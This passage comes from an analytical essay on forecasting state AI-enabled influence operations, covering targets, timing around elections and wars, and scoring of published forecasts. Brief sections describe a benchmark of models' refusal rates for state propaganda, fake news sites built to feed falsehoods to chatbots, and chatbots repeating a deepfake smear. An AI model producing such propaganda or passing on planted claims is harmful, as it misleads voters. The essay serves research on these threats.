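China's campaign against Sanae Takaichi fits less well. In October 2025, shortly before she became Japan's prime minister, the user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit her. She had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI listed the plan's six themes, which included immigration, the cost of living, her supposed far-right leanings and American tariffs, and none of them promoted a rival politician. The plan looks more like punishment for her criticism than an attempt to get a friendlier leader, and a forecaster would have had to predict that criticism. The campaign was also feeble. Most of the posts OpenAI found had no engagement, and by the user's own account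 the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

Any predictor looks good if only its hits are checked. Georgia voted in October 2024 and Romania in November 2024, both with a wide gap between the main contenders' attitudes to Russia, but neither country is among the 26 pairs. Something certainly happened in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign in favour of Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate friendly to Moscow. Whether or not that campaign used AI, it does not appear in a tally built on two developers' reports. The policy gap may therefore be a better guide to targets than the disclosures can show.

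The list of known targets also depends on outside leads. OpenAI began investigating No Bell, the operation aimed at South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola, after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic's case in Bangui also began with a tip. Those two leads account for all five African countries on Russia's list. Without them, Russia would have 15 known targets, and the loose rivalry rule would have a recall of 73% (11 of 15) instead of 55%. Two more leads from Africa or Asia could also push recall below 50%.

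## When campaigns start: elections, wars and new AI tools

A forecaster who has identified the right sender and target still has to predict when the campaign will start. A model built only on slow-changing structural predictors gives a Russian campaign against Moldova the same probability in every month of the year. It can rank Russia and Moldova far above Bhutan and Paraguay, but Moldova's election officials can't use it to tell when to expect a campaign.

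Forecasting when an operation will start requires a predictor that changes over months, as Russian diplomacy did before the 2022 invasion in Springman and colleagues' data. Elections, wars and new AI tools are the obvious candidates, but forecasters get more notice of some than others. Most election dates are known years ahead, including the American midterms in November 2026, while wars come with little warning. A new AI tool becomes available to nearly every government on the same day.

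### Elections in South Korea

The longest record of influence activity around elections comes from Naver News, the main news source for 63% of South Korean adults. For *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues collected 112 million comments that about four million users posted there between April 2006 and March 2025.

Kim and colleagues started with 70 troll accounts that South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy had exposed in 2024. They then gathered comments by those accounts' followers, by the users the accounts followed, and by everyone who had commented on the same 262,875 articles. A language model sorted the comments by whether the writer seemed to come from a certain neighbouring state, which the researchers do not name, whether the comment expressed moral praise or condemnation, and which country it was about. The model judged where a writer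 came from using Naver's region labels, which are based on IP addresses, and foreign-sounding phrases. A comment counted as troll content if, for example, a suspected foreigner condemned South Korea.

A second model classified accounts as suspected trolls or ordinary users based on 24 features, such as how often an account repeated itself and whether it followed the known trolls. The researchers trained it on the 70 known trolls and 81 ordinary users whom they had checked by hand. It flagged 23,998 more suspects, about 0.6% of all users.

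The table compares weeks within 30 days of a major election with all other weeks.

| Weekly average | Other weeks | Election weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New suspected trolls | 22.6 | 34.2 | +51% |
| New ordinary commenters | 3,893 | 4,828 | +24% |
| Suspected trolls as a share of newcomers | 0.82% | 0.91% | +11% |

The 51% overstates the effect, because elections draw in ordinary commenters too. The trolls' share of newcomers rose by only 11% if we average each week's share, or 22% if we divide the average weekly number of new trolls by the average weekly number of newcomers. Elections therefore seem to bring in perhaps a tenth to a fifth more trolls than the general rise in newcomers would produce.

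The biggest spike, 635 new suspects, came around the presidential election of May 2017. The vote had been scheduled for December until a court removed President Park Geun-hye in March, so a forecaster would have had two months' notice of the new date. The number of troll comments peaked later, in 2018. Kim and colleagues link that peak partly to the dispute over South Korea's deployment of THAAD, an American missile-defence system.

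The detection method is the weak point. If the model wrongly flagged just one ordinary user in 200, about 20,000 of the suspected trolls, most of the list, would be ordinary users. A test on 81 ordinary users can't rule out an error rate that low. The comment classifier also labelled 22% of the average ordinary user's comments as troll content, and angry citizens who write like trolls probably also join before elections. Still, the suspects' daily activity followed that of the known trolls more closely (a correlation of 0.81) than ordinary users' activity did (0.65), so the list isn't just noise.

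Even if every suspect is a real troll, an operation that adds accounts before each election for 15 years has started only once. A count of starts would therefore barely reflect South Korea's elections, even though they mattered to the operators.

### European votes from 2024 to 2026

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, logged 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. EEAS (2026) found that specific events, especially breaking news and elections, triggered nearly half of them. Moldova, which has fewer than three million people and held a parliamentary election that September, was the target of 94 incidents. Germany, which also held an election that year, was the target of 71, and the United States of 51.

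Moldova's election is also the best documented. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, through which the G7 governments track foreign interference, monitored it from November 2024 to October 2025 and found more than 450 pieces of content from known Russian operations. Activity peaked on the weekend of the vote, 27 and 28 September. In the weeks before the vote, an operation called Storm-1516 set up at least 45 websites that posed as Moldovan or Romanian media. Another, Operation Undercut, lost its network of X accounts on 22 September and had a new one running within 24 hours.

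A third operation, Matryoshka, invented 39 stories about Moldova in the three months after the authorities called the election and none the year before, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites (Euronews, 2025). But Moldova also held a presidential election and a referendum on joining the EU in October 2024. If the zero covers all of 2024, Matryoshka invented no stories about Moldova around two important votes, even though Russia was certainly targeting the country. Elections would then be a fair guide to when some operation will be active but a poor guide to when a particular one will be.

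The visible part of a campaign can also come very late. In Romania, the TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu lifted him from obscurity in about two weeks, but Telegram groups supporting him had existed for years, according to PoliticsGeo's *Targeted Disruption*.

After Moldova voted, EEAS found the same Russian networks and tactics in Armenia, which was due to vote in June 2026. It recorded 18 incidents against Armenia in 2025, all at least five months before the vote. In June 2026 DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, reported that Evrazia, a Russian organisation under sanctions, had taken its Moldovan methods to Armenia. DFRLab also described Kremlin-aligned claims of EU interference ahead of Bulgaria's election.

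This evidence is persuasive about Russia, but it can't show how much an election raises the risk, because monitors mostly don't watch as closely in quiet months as they do before a vote. EEAS acknowledges that its data reflect where it looks.

### Wars

On 28 February 2026 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States soon joined in. Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells social media monitoring, counted more than 37,000 pro-Iranian items on four platforms between 28 February and 7 March (*The AI Propaganda War*, 2026). They drew over 145 million views, about 72% of them on TikTok. Many were AI-generated videos of events that had not happened, such as strikes on American aircraft carriers or on the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. One TikTok account had been dormant for months and became active as soon as the war began. Some of its captions seemed to contain the prompts for the video generator, and its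 most popular video drew 2.9 million views.

Cyabra's totals should be read with caution because it describes all 37,000 items as AI-generated or manipulated in one place, but only as content promoting Iran's narrative in another. It attributes about 18 million potential views, roughly an eighth of the total, to fake accounts. Its case that Iran directed the campaign rests largely on themes and a hashtag that earlier Iranian campaigns had also used, but someone else could have copied the hashtag.

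ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* describes two networks of about 20 X accounts each, whose posts, some of them false or AI-generated, drew more than a billion views in the war's first month. Iranian embassies shared posts from one of the networks, but ISD found no other sign that a state was involved with either. Ward (2026) noted in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war* that some people posted fakes about the war simply to earn money from clicks. Scoring a forecast on the amount of pro-Iranian AI content would therefore attribute a good deal of independent work to the Iranian government.

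The best-supported case is much smaller. *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) exposed at least 62 accounts that it tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Some posed as people in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile, and others as Scots, English and Irish. Before the war, the British and Irish personas attacked the Labour government and the royal family. Within 24 hours of the fighting starting, they were posting Iranian war propaganda, according to The Jerusalem Post. Murray told Euronews (2026) that the accounts had "completely pivoted". Their posts included AI-generated images of wrecked American bases.

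This case is awkward for a forecaster because the war only changed the subject of an operation that was already running. A question about whether an operation started in March 2026 would resolve no, while a question about whether one was under way would resolve yes both before and after the war began.

Wars may also bring new operations. According to CSIS's *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars*, Iranian influence operations rose from roughly six in all of 2021 to eleven in October 2023 alone, the month of Hamas's attack on Israel. That is about 22 times the monthly average for 2021, but the comparison leaves out 2022 and most of 2023, when the rate may already have been rising.

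The war in Ukraine has changed which countries Russia targets. Sadowski and Wahlstrom (2026) write in *The Bear Necessities*, an analysis for Google, that Russian campaigns concentrated almost entirely on Ukraine after the 2022 invasion and are now gradually returning to their older targets, chiefly the United States and Europe. EEAS reports that during 2025 Russia went from dividing its attention between the EU and the United States to concentrating on Europe. The two accounts can both be right about Europe because they use different starting points, but they leave the trend for the United States unclear. Neither gives monthly counts that would date the change.

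Russian operators also respond to wars that Russia is not fighting. Iran shot down an American F-15 on 3 April 2026. By 7 April, Graphika's *Iran War Monitoring the Online Threat Landscape* (2026) had logged Russian state media and websites in the Russian Portal Kombat network presenting the loss as a "black day" for the US Air Force. A model that predicted the timing of Russian activity only from relations between Moscow and Washington would have missed the cause.

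### How long operators take to adopt a new tool

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI tools' release dates with their first use in influence operations. The table gives a rough one based on early, well-known disclosures, so finding an earlier case could shorten any of the lags.

| Material | Usable tool and its public release | Early disclosed use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | StyleGAN, which generates faces (February 2019) | Profile photos in a pro-Trump network that Facebook removed (December 2019) | 10 months |
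| Text | ChatGPT (November 2022) | OpenAI's first report on influence operations (May 2024) | 18 months |
| Video | Synthesia's artificial presenters (by 2021) | Invented newsreaders in pro-Chinese videos (February 2023) | Over a year |
| Agents | Claude Code (February 2025) | The Istanbul company's election platform for Malaysia (September 2026) | 19 months |

The agent row depends on what counts as an agent. In the influence-for-hire network that Anthropic exposed in 2025, Claude chose when each fake persona should comment, like or share. This is agent-like behaviour, but it needed only a chatbot and some ordinary code. All four lags include the time investigators took to notice and publish, so operators must have adopted the tools sooner than the table shows.

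States take longer to use AI routinely than to first try it. In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, Iranian operators were still passing off old footage as new, according to CSIS. By the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, EDMO's *The First AI War* documented AI-generated images and videos in circulation. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* suggests that the 2026 war, which began more than three years after ChatGPT's release, may be the first in which generative AI played a key role. EEAS recorded 41 incidents involving AI in 2024 and 147 in 2025.

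A tool's release is still a weak predictor of when a given state will act against a given target. States mainly use new AI tools in operations they would have run anyway. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, similarly concluded that in the first half of 2026 AI made Iran's existing methods faster and larger in scale, but Iran's strength still came from the methods themselves.

States that want to use AI to write propaganda may not need to wait for a new model. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models in *InfoOps Bench* to write posts promoting real claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. The most resistant model refused or defused the claim 91% of the time, and the least resistant did so 9% of the time.

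### Four dates for one operation

Reports of influence operations often fail to distinguish four dates. Preparation is when operators register accounts, hire staff or make material, and launch is when they begin posting to their audience. Detection is when an outsider notices, and publication is when the public finds out.

Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) has enough detail to date all four, at least roughly, for one operation. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government, and named it PRISONBREAK. The operators created the accounts between February and December 2023 but did 99.5% of their posting from January 2025 on. On 23 June 2025, while Israel was bombing Evin Prison in Tehran, one account posted an AI-generated video of the strike, which several news outlets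 mistook for real footage. The timing suggests that the operators knew about the attack beforehand.

Researchers at Clemson University noticed the network through accounts that had interacted with the video, and passed the case to Citizen Lab. They did not give the date. Citizen Lab published its findings on 14 October 2025, 32 months after the operators registered the first accounts and nine months after the launch. It judged that an Israeli agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, most likely ran the operation, but could not rule out that the United States was responsible.

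The earlier tally of senders omits this case because it used only the two AI developers' disclosures. Adding Israel as a fifth strict sender would lower the persistence list's F1 score from 0.80 to 0.73, because Israel is not one of the list's six governments.

The choice of date can also determine which forecast scores better. Suppose that in December 2024 two forecasters gave monthly probabilities for the start of an Israeli influence operation against Iran in 2025. One expected a war in June and gave that month 40% and each of the other months 5%. The other gave every month a probability of one in twelve. The table gives their Brier scores over the twelve months.

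| Date that counts as the event | When it happened | War forecast | Even forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 2023, so no event in 2025 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Launch | January 2025 | 0.091 | 0.076 |
| First posts with clear signs of AI | June 2025 | 0.032 | 0.076 |
| Detection | Between 23 June and 14 October 2025 | 0.032 if June, otherwise 0.091 | 0.076 |
| Publication | October 2025 | 0.091 | 0.076 |

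The war forecast scores much better than the even forecast if the event is the first use of AI, but worse if the event is the launch or the publication. Anyone who scored the two in September 2025 would have recorded a no for every month and preferred the even forecast. The launch date usually becomes known only after publication, so forecasts of it usually can't be scored until then.

Seeing a campaign being prepared would give the most warning, but outsiders rarely see this in time. ISW's *Warning Russia May Be Planning Violent Protests After the Moldovan Elections* reports that Bloomberg obtained Russian presidential documents about interfering in Moldova's September 2025 election. Officials had finalised the documents that spring, but Bloomberg published its report only six days before the vote.

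Publication dates are also misleading because researchers have reasons to publish when people are paying attention. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) exposed a Russia-linked operation in Moldova four days before the vote, although the operation had been active since at least 2024. In late 2025, ISD identified Iranian accounts posing as young people from Northern Ireland, and *Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani* (O'Connor, 2026) described them on 31 March, a month into the war. A model fitted to publication dates would partly predict when researchers publish.

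### Raising the base rate before an election

A hazard is the chance that an operation starts in a given month if none is already under way. A simple model takes the pair's base hazard, which the structural predictors supply, and multiplies it by a trigger:

hazard in a month = base hazard × multiplier

The chance that at least one campaign starts over several months is one minus the product of the monthly chances that none starts. The figures below are invented, and the multiplier is 3 for each of the last three months before an election.

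| Invented pair | Base hazard per month | Three ordinary months | Last three months before an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known sender and a hostile neighbour | 2% | 5.9% | 16.9% |
| Known sender and a distant country | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Two states with no quarrel | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.009% |

For the first pair, the chance that a campaign starts is 2% × 3 = 6% in each of the three months before the election, or 1 − 0.94³ = 16.9% over the three months. Over a whole year, the election raises the chance of a start from 21.5% to 30.8%. The distant country's risk also triples before an election, but it stays below the neighbour's risk in an ordinary quarter. The election changes when the risk is highest, but the size of the risk still depends mostly on the structural predictors.

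The result depends heavily on the multiplier, which nobody has measured for AI-enabled operations. The South Korean data, which cover accounts rather than operations, suggest a multiplier of about 1.2 at most after allowing for the general rush of new users. At 1.2, the neighbour's risk in the last three months is only 7.0%.

A war may or may not happen, so the forecaster has to weight its effect by its probability. If a war would multiply the neighbour's 2% monthly hazard by 10, and the chance of war next month is 5%, the hazard for that month is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. That is less than half of the 6% that comes with a scheduled election, even though a war would be a much stronger trigger.

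If 50 pairs like the first had elections in the same month, the forecaster should expect about three campaigns to start but could not say in which pairs.

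## Published forecasts and how they fared

Few published forecasts of foreign influence give a probability for a pair of states in a given month. Most name a few states and an election without giving odds. Some are still specific enough to check, several of them against the American elections of 2024 and 2026.

### Schneier's extra country at every election

In a 2023 essay for *The Conversation*, republished by Scientific American as *How AI Could Help China and Russia Meddle in U.S. Elections*, the security expert Bruce Schneier claimed that one more country had tried to influence each American national election since 2016: first Russia, then China, then Iran. He expected more countries to join them because generative AI makes propaganda cheaper.

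The pattern was never quite that neat, because Schneier lists three countries and Americans voted in four national elections between 2016 and 2022. Cuba could be the fourth country. Matishak (2026) reports in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* that American agencies concluded Cuba backed or denigrated specific candidates in 2022. But their declassified review of the 2020 election had already mentioned smaller efforts by Cuba, Venezuela and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports. If small efforts count, several newcomers appeared in 2020 and possibly none in 2022.

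If the series continued, one new country would appear in 2024 and another in 2026. None was publicly identified in 2024. Anonymous sources told Matishak that the agencies' classified review of the 2024 election found campaigns by major rivals such as Russia, Iran and China.

The second prediction did better. In October 2026 Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described a new classified assessment to reporters and named North Korea along with Russia, China and Iran (Matishak 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). That would make one of the two predictions correct, but it rests on one lawmaker's summary. Nobody has publicly documented a North Korean operation aimed at the midterms, and Himes, as reported, didn't say whether North Korea used AI.

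Schneier's reasoning about cost also has some official support. Administration officials told Congress in September 2026 that a wider variety of actors now ran influence campaigns, from Hezbollah to groups with fewer resources, and attributed this to AI tools. The tally of developers' disclosures includes no states new to running such campaigns. Both can be right, since Hezbollah is neither a state nor a newcomer, and small groups may use models that no company monitors.

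Schneier also wrote in the essay that China cared a great deal about the elections in Taiwan, Indonesia and India, that Russia cared about those in Britain, Poland and Germany, and that everyone cared about the United States. If we treat this as a forecast of targets, which it isn't quite, it names eight sender-target pairs. Six of them are among the 25 pairs disclosed for China and Russia since May 2024, and the two misses are China's pairs with Indonesia and India. A precision of 75% is very good, but researchers had already found at least four of the six correct pairs by 2020. Schneier also left out all nine of Russia's targets in Africa and Latin America.

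### What officials warned of before the 2024 election

At a 2023 conference, Schneier heard representatives of US cybersecurity agencies say they expected Russia, China and Iran to run influence campaigns again in 2024, along with domestic actors. In April 2024, three agencies published a guide that named the same countries and warned that they were using generative AI (Nextgov, *Foreign adversaries using AI to push disinformation, crumble election process, US warns*, 2024). All three countries did run campaigns, but the persistence baseline, which assumes that past senders will continue, would have given the same list, so the agencies earn little credit for predicting the senders.

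These forecasts deserve more credit for describing how each country would behave. In July 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024), intelligence analysts thought China would stay out of the presidential race because it saw little gain in choosing between the two parties. This is the policy-gap argument applied to a case where the gap is about zero. Officials were also watching for Chinese interference in down-ballot races, as they had seen in 2022.

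The classified review fits this forecast, as far as Matishak's sources describe it. Moscow ran the largest effort and tried to help Donald Trump against Kamala Harris, while Beijing targeted specific races. However, "watching for" something gives no probability, so officials would have been equally right if China had left those races alone. The same agencies made the forecast and judged the outcome.

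The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) wrote in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that Russia had produced the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video, but that AI was speeding up foreign operations without revolutionising them. It thought the danger depended on whether foreign actors could get around the restrictions in AI tools without detection, build sophisticated models of their own, and target and spread the results. Disclosures since then show some progress on the first two but little on targeting and spreading the content.

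One of the larger Russian efforts that year relied mainly on money. According to Axios' *2024's triple threats on election disinformation* (2024), the Justice Department alleged that Russia paid nearly $10 million to hire American influencers, some with millions of followers. The department also seized 32 internet domains.

### Turning official language into probabilities

Official warnings lack numerical probabilities, which May, Palace and colleagues (2026) tried to supply. In *From Russia with Influence?*, they used OpenAI's language tools to convert the wording of intelligence assessments and outside research into probabilities for the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, then projected those probabilities to 2036.

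To convert a passage into a probability, the software identifies which country it is about, rates how certain it sounds, and assigns a number from a scale that the CIA analyst Sherman Kent devised in the 1960s. On that scale, "almost certain" means 93–99% and "probable" means 75–85%. Agreement between sources raises the number, and a single ambiguous source lowers it.

The 2017 American assessment, for example, expressed "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign, and the researchers scored Russia in 2016 at 0.95. They drew 10,000 random values from a bell curve around each score to produce an average and a range. To make forecasts, they fitted a straight line to each country's scores and extended it.

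| Election | Russia | China | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.949 | 0.299 | 0.400 |
| 2020 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.599 |
| 2024 | 0.949 | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| 2028 (forecast) | 0.997 | 0.700 | 0.717 |
| 2032 (forecast) | 0.999 | 0.701 | 0.740 |
| 2036 (forecast) | 1.000 | 0.725 | 0.765 |

Most of the forecasts don't follow from the scores above them. Russia's score is the same in 2016 and 2024, so a straight line through its three scores is flat, at about 0.93, and can't reach the published forecast of 1.000. May and colleagues report a slope of 0.0209 a year for Russia, which is the average of the three countries' slopes. For China, a straight line gives 0.70 in 2028, which matches the published forecast, then 0.83 and 0.95, which don't. For Iran, it gives 0.80, 0.92 and 1.05, but a probability can't exceed 1.

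The scale used to convert words into percentages also matters. Since 2015, a directive has required American intelligence analysts to use "probably" to mean 55–80%. Reading their "probably" on Kent's scale raises the midpoint from about 68% to 80%. The directive also separates how likely an event is from how confident analysts are in their evidence, so "high confidence" does not mean 95% on either scale.

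May and colleagues report highly significant differences between election years, but they tested 90,000 values they had simulated themselves, so the tests add no evidence. Simulating ten times as many values would have made the test statistics about ten times larger without adding any information about Russia.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the numbers would not be independent evidence. They measure how sure officials sounded that something had already happened. Officials and outside researchers often work from the same platform data and leads, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. If officials stop publishing, the method has less language to score, however active Russia is. The obvious way to check the 2028 forecast would be against the intelligence agencies' own review of that election.

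The researchers rightly present the results as a demonstration of a method, not a measure of interference. Their complaint about vague wording is also fair, and they cite research in which analysts' numerical readings of the same phrase differed by more than 30 percentage points.

The 2028 forecast can be scored if someone first defines interference. One possible definition is running an influence campaign around the election. If Russia, China and Iran all do so, as they did in 2024, the forecast's Brier score is 0.057, while the persistence baseline, which gives each country a probability of 1, scores a perfect 0. If only China stays out, the forecast scores 0.19 and the baseline scores 0.33, so the forecast is better. The framework can therefore beat the baseline only if one of the three countries drops out. It can't predict a newcomer because it covers no other countries.

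### The midterms of November 2026

In 2024, agencies sometimes issued public statements more than once a week. Matishak reported that officials told Congress in September 2026 that they would write two more classified reports before the midterms and release nothing further to the public. The public therefore learned of official warnings mainly from lawmakers and anonymous sources.

*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), a Bloomberg story from mid-October, gives the fullest account. Its sources described Russia as the most aggressive of the three countries. One source said Russia was trying to discredit lawmakers who had supported Ukraine, China was targeting races relevant to its relations with the United States, and Iran was trying to undermine faith in the electoral system. The story also reported concern that rivals might plant material for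 AI chatbots to repeat.

Much of this described campaigns already under way. In early September, Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, had warned of AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to urge people not to vote for Democrats. It attributed them to the Russian network Matryoshka, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). The videos' view counts were partly fake. Some clips reached 200,000 views in an hour and then stopped gaining views, with almost no likes or reposts.

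By the counting rules for directed pairs, the three main warnings had also come true before October. Murray and Linvill exposed fake Texan personas run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards in March, and OpenAI disclosed Chinese operations aimed at Americans in June and Russian ones in August. Of the four states Himes named, only North Korea would have formed a new pair with the United States.

The best-known case came five days after the Bloomberg story. On 20 October, the day after early voting opened in Texas, a video on X falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual assault. It had more than 850,000 views within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, who used to run the intelligence office's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes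 the video as likely AI-generated.

Shalev (2026) reports in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* that the account was about a month old and used a real man's name and photo. Shalev writes a partisan newsletter, but he cites a fact-checking site. The man told the site that the person in the video was "not me".

Researchers at Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University attributed the video to Storm-1516, the Russian operation that had built fake news sites before Moldova's election. Storm-1516 had made a similar false accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. Anyone who expected it to repeat itself would have been right about the source, the target's party and the type of smear, but wrong about the candidate.

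The morning after the video appeared, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false accusation to NewsGuard. This partly supports the warning about chatbots, but Brandt notes that Storm-1516 may have benefited by accident. There are few reliable pages about a new rumour, so a chatbot that searches the web may find little except the rumour.

Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, describes a second case, which looks deliberate. The Israeli security firm VisionHeight found a network of fake local news sites in at least 14 states, with names such as "Wolverine State Report". Their pages repeat, hundreds of times with small changes, that a given candidate is the stronger choice on housing, taxes or some other issue. People would find these pages unreadable, but they suit a chatbot looking for a direct answer. The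 sites explicitly allow the crawlers of the big American AI companies, and the chatbot Perplexity cited one of the sites as its first source. VisionHeight has not attributed the network to anyone, and a domestic political consultant could have built it as easily as a foreign government.

| Warning | What was public by the vote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Russia discredits lawmakers who backed Ukraine | Celebrity videos, Talarico video | Right about the sender, partly right about the targets |
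| China targets selected races | No race named | Can't be scored |
| Iran undermines trust in elections | Fake journalists' material, some of it on American politics | Can't be scored |
| North Korea is active | Himes's remark | Can't be scored |
| Rivals feed falsehoods to chatbots | Talarico answers, local news sites | It happened, but perhaps by accident or by someone else |

The forecast of Russia's targets was only partly right because Talarico had never sat in Congress and so had no record of votes on Ukraine. Himes and Senator Mark Warner also thought Russia might target pro-Ukrainian Republicans, according to Meduza, but the videos that researchers exposed attacked Democrats.

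On the night before the vote, Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico*, could find no case of the government publicly naming who was responsible. That fits the officials' plan to keep their reports classified. The two lawmakers who named Russia are Democrats, whose party was the target, but the independent researchers agree with them about Russia's role. A final score may take years, since the public was still waiting in September 2026 for a declassified version of the review of the 2024 election.

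### Forecasts too vague to score, and one rewritten

Several predictions about 2026 were almost impossible to prove wrong. Drozdiak reported worries that adversaries "could" bring AI-planned campaigns to the midterms, which would have been true whatever happened. Bret Schafer of ISD told her that AI agents would make Russia, China and Iran "better". He is probably right, but nobody can check this without a measure of "better", such as real audience per operation.

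The Canadian cyber agency's assessments of threats to elections count past cases, which gives a base rate, and use probability words with defined meanings. With enough assessments, readers could check whether events the agency called very likely happened about as often as the definition implies. Among academic forecasts, Kohn's ranked list of pairs can be scored in its current form.

Hanhijärvi's forecast for Hybrid CoE is a good candidate for rewriting, because it already names two states and contains a probability. She considers it highly likely that China-linked actors will keep developing their AI capabilities and skills, with Russia lagging behind. But the forecast has no deadline, and "capabilities" could mean almost anything. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus need an event, a date and a source that settles the answer. A version that meets those requirements might read:

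> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, EEAS and VIGINUM together report more influence operations in which Chinese state operators used Chinese-made AI models than operations in which Russian state operators used Russian-made ones? A tie counts as no. Scoring takes place on 30 June 2029 and again two years later.

This wording leaves out part of what Hanhijärvi meant, including the operators' skill, but two people could now agree on the answer. If "highly likely" means the same as "very likely" on the American scale, 80–95%, the forecast is about 0.875, the midpoint. Its Brier score would be 0.016 if the answer is yes and 0.77 if it is no.

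She should probably put a lower number on the rewritten question, though, because operators who use domestic models are the hardest for these organisations to detect. If there is only a 60% chance that the reports would show China pulling ahead when it had done so, the probability falls to 0.875 × 0.6, or about 53%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since the campaign against Japan's prime minister that OpenAI disclosed in February 2026 would already have counted.
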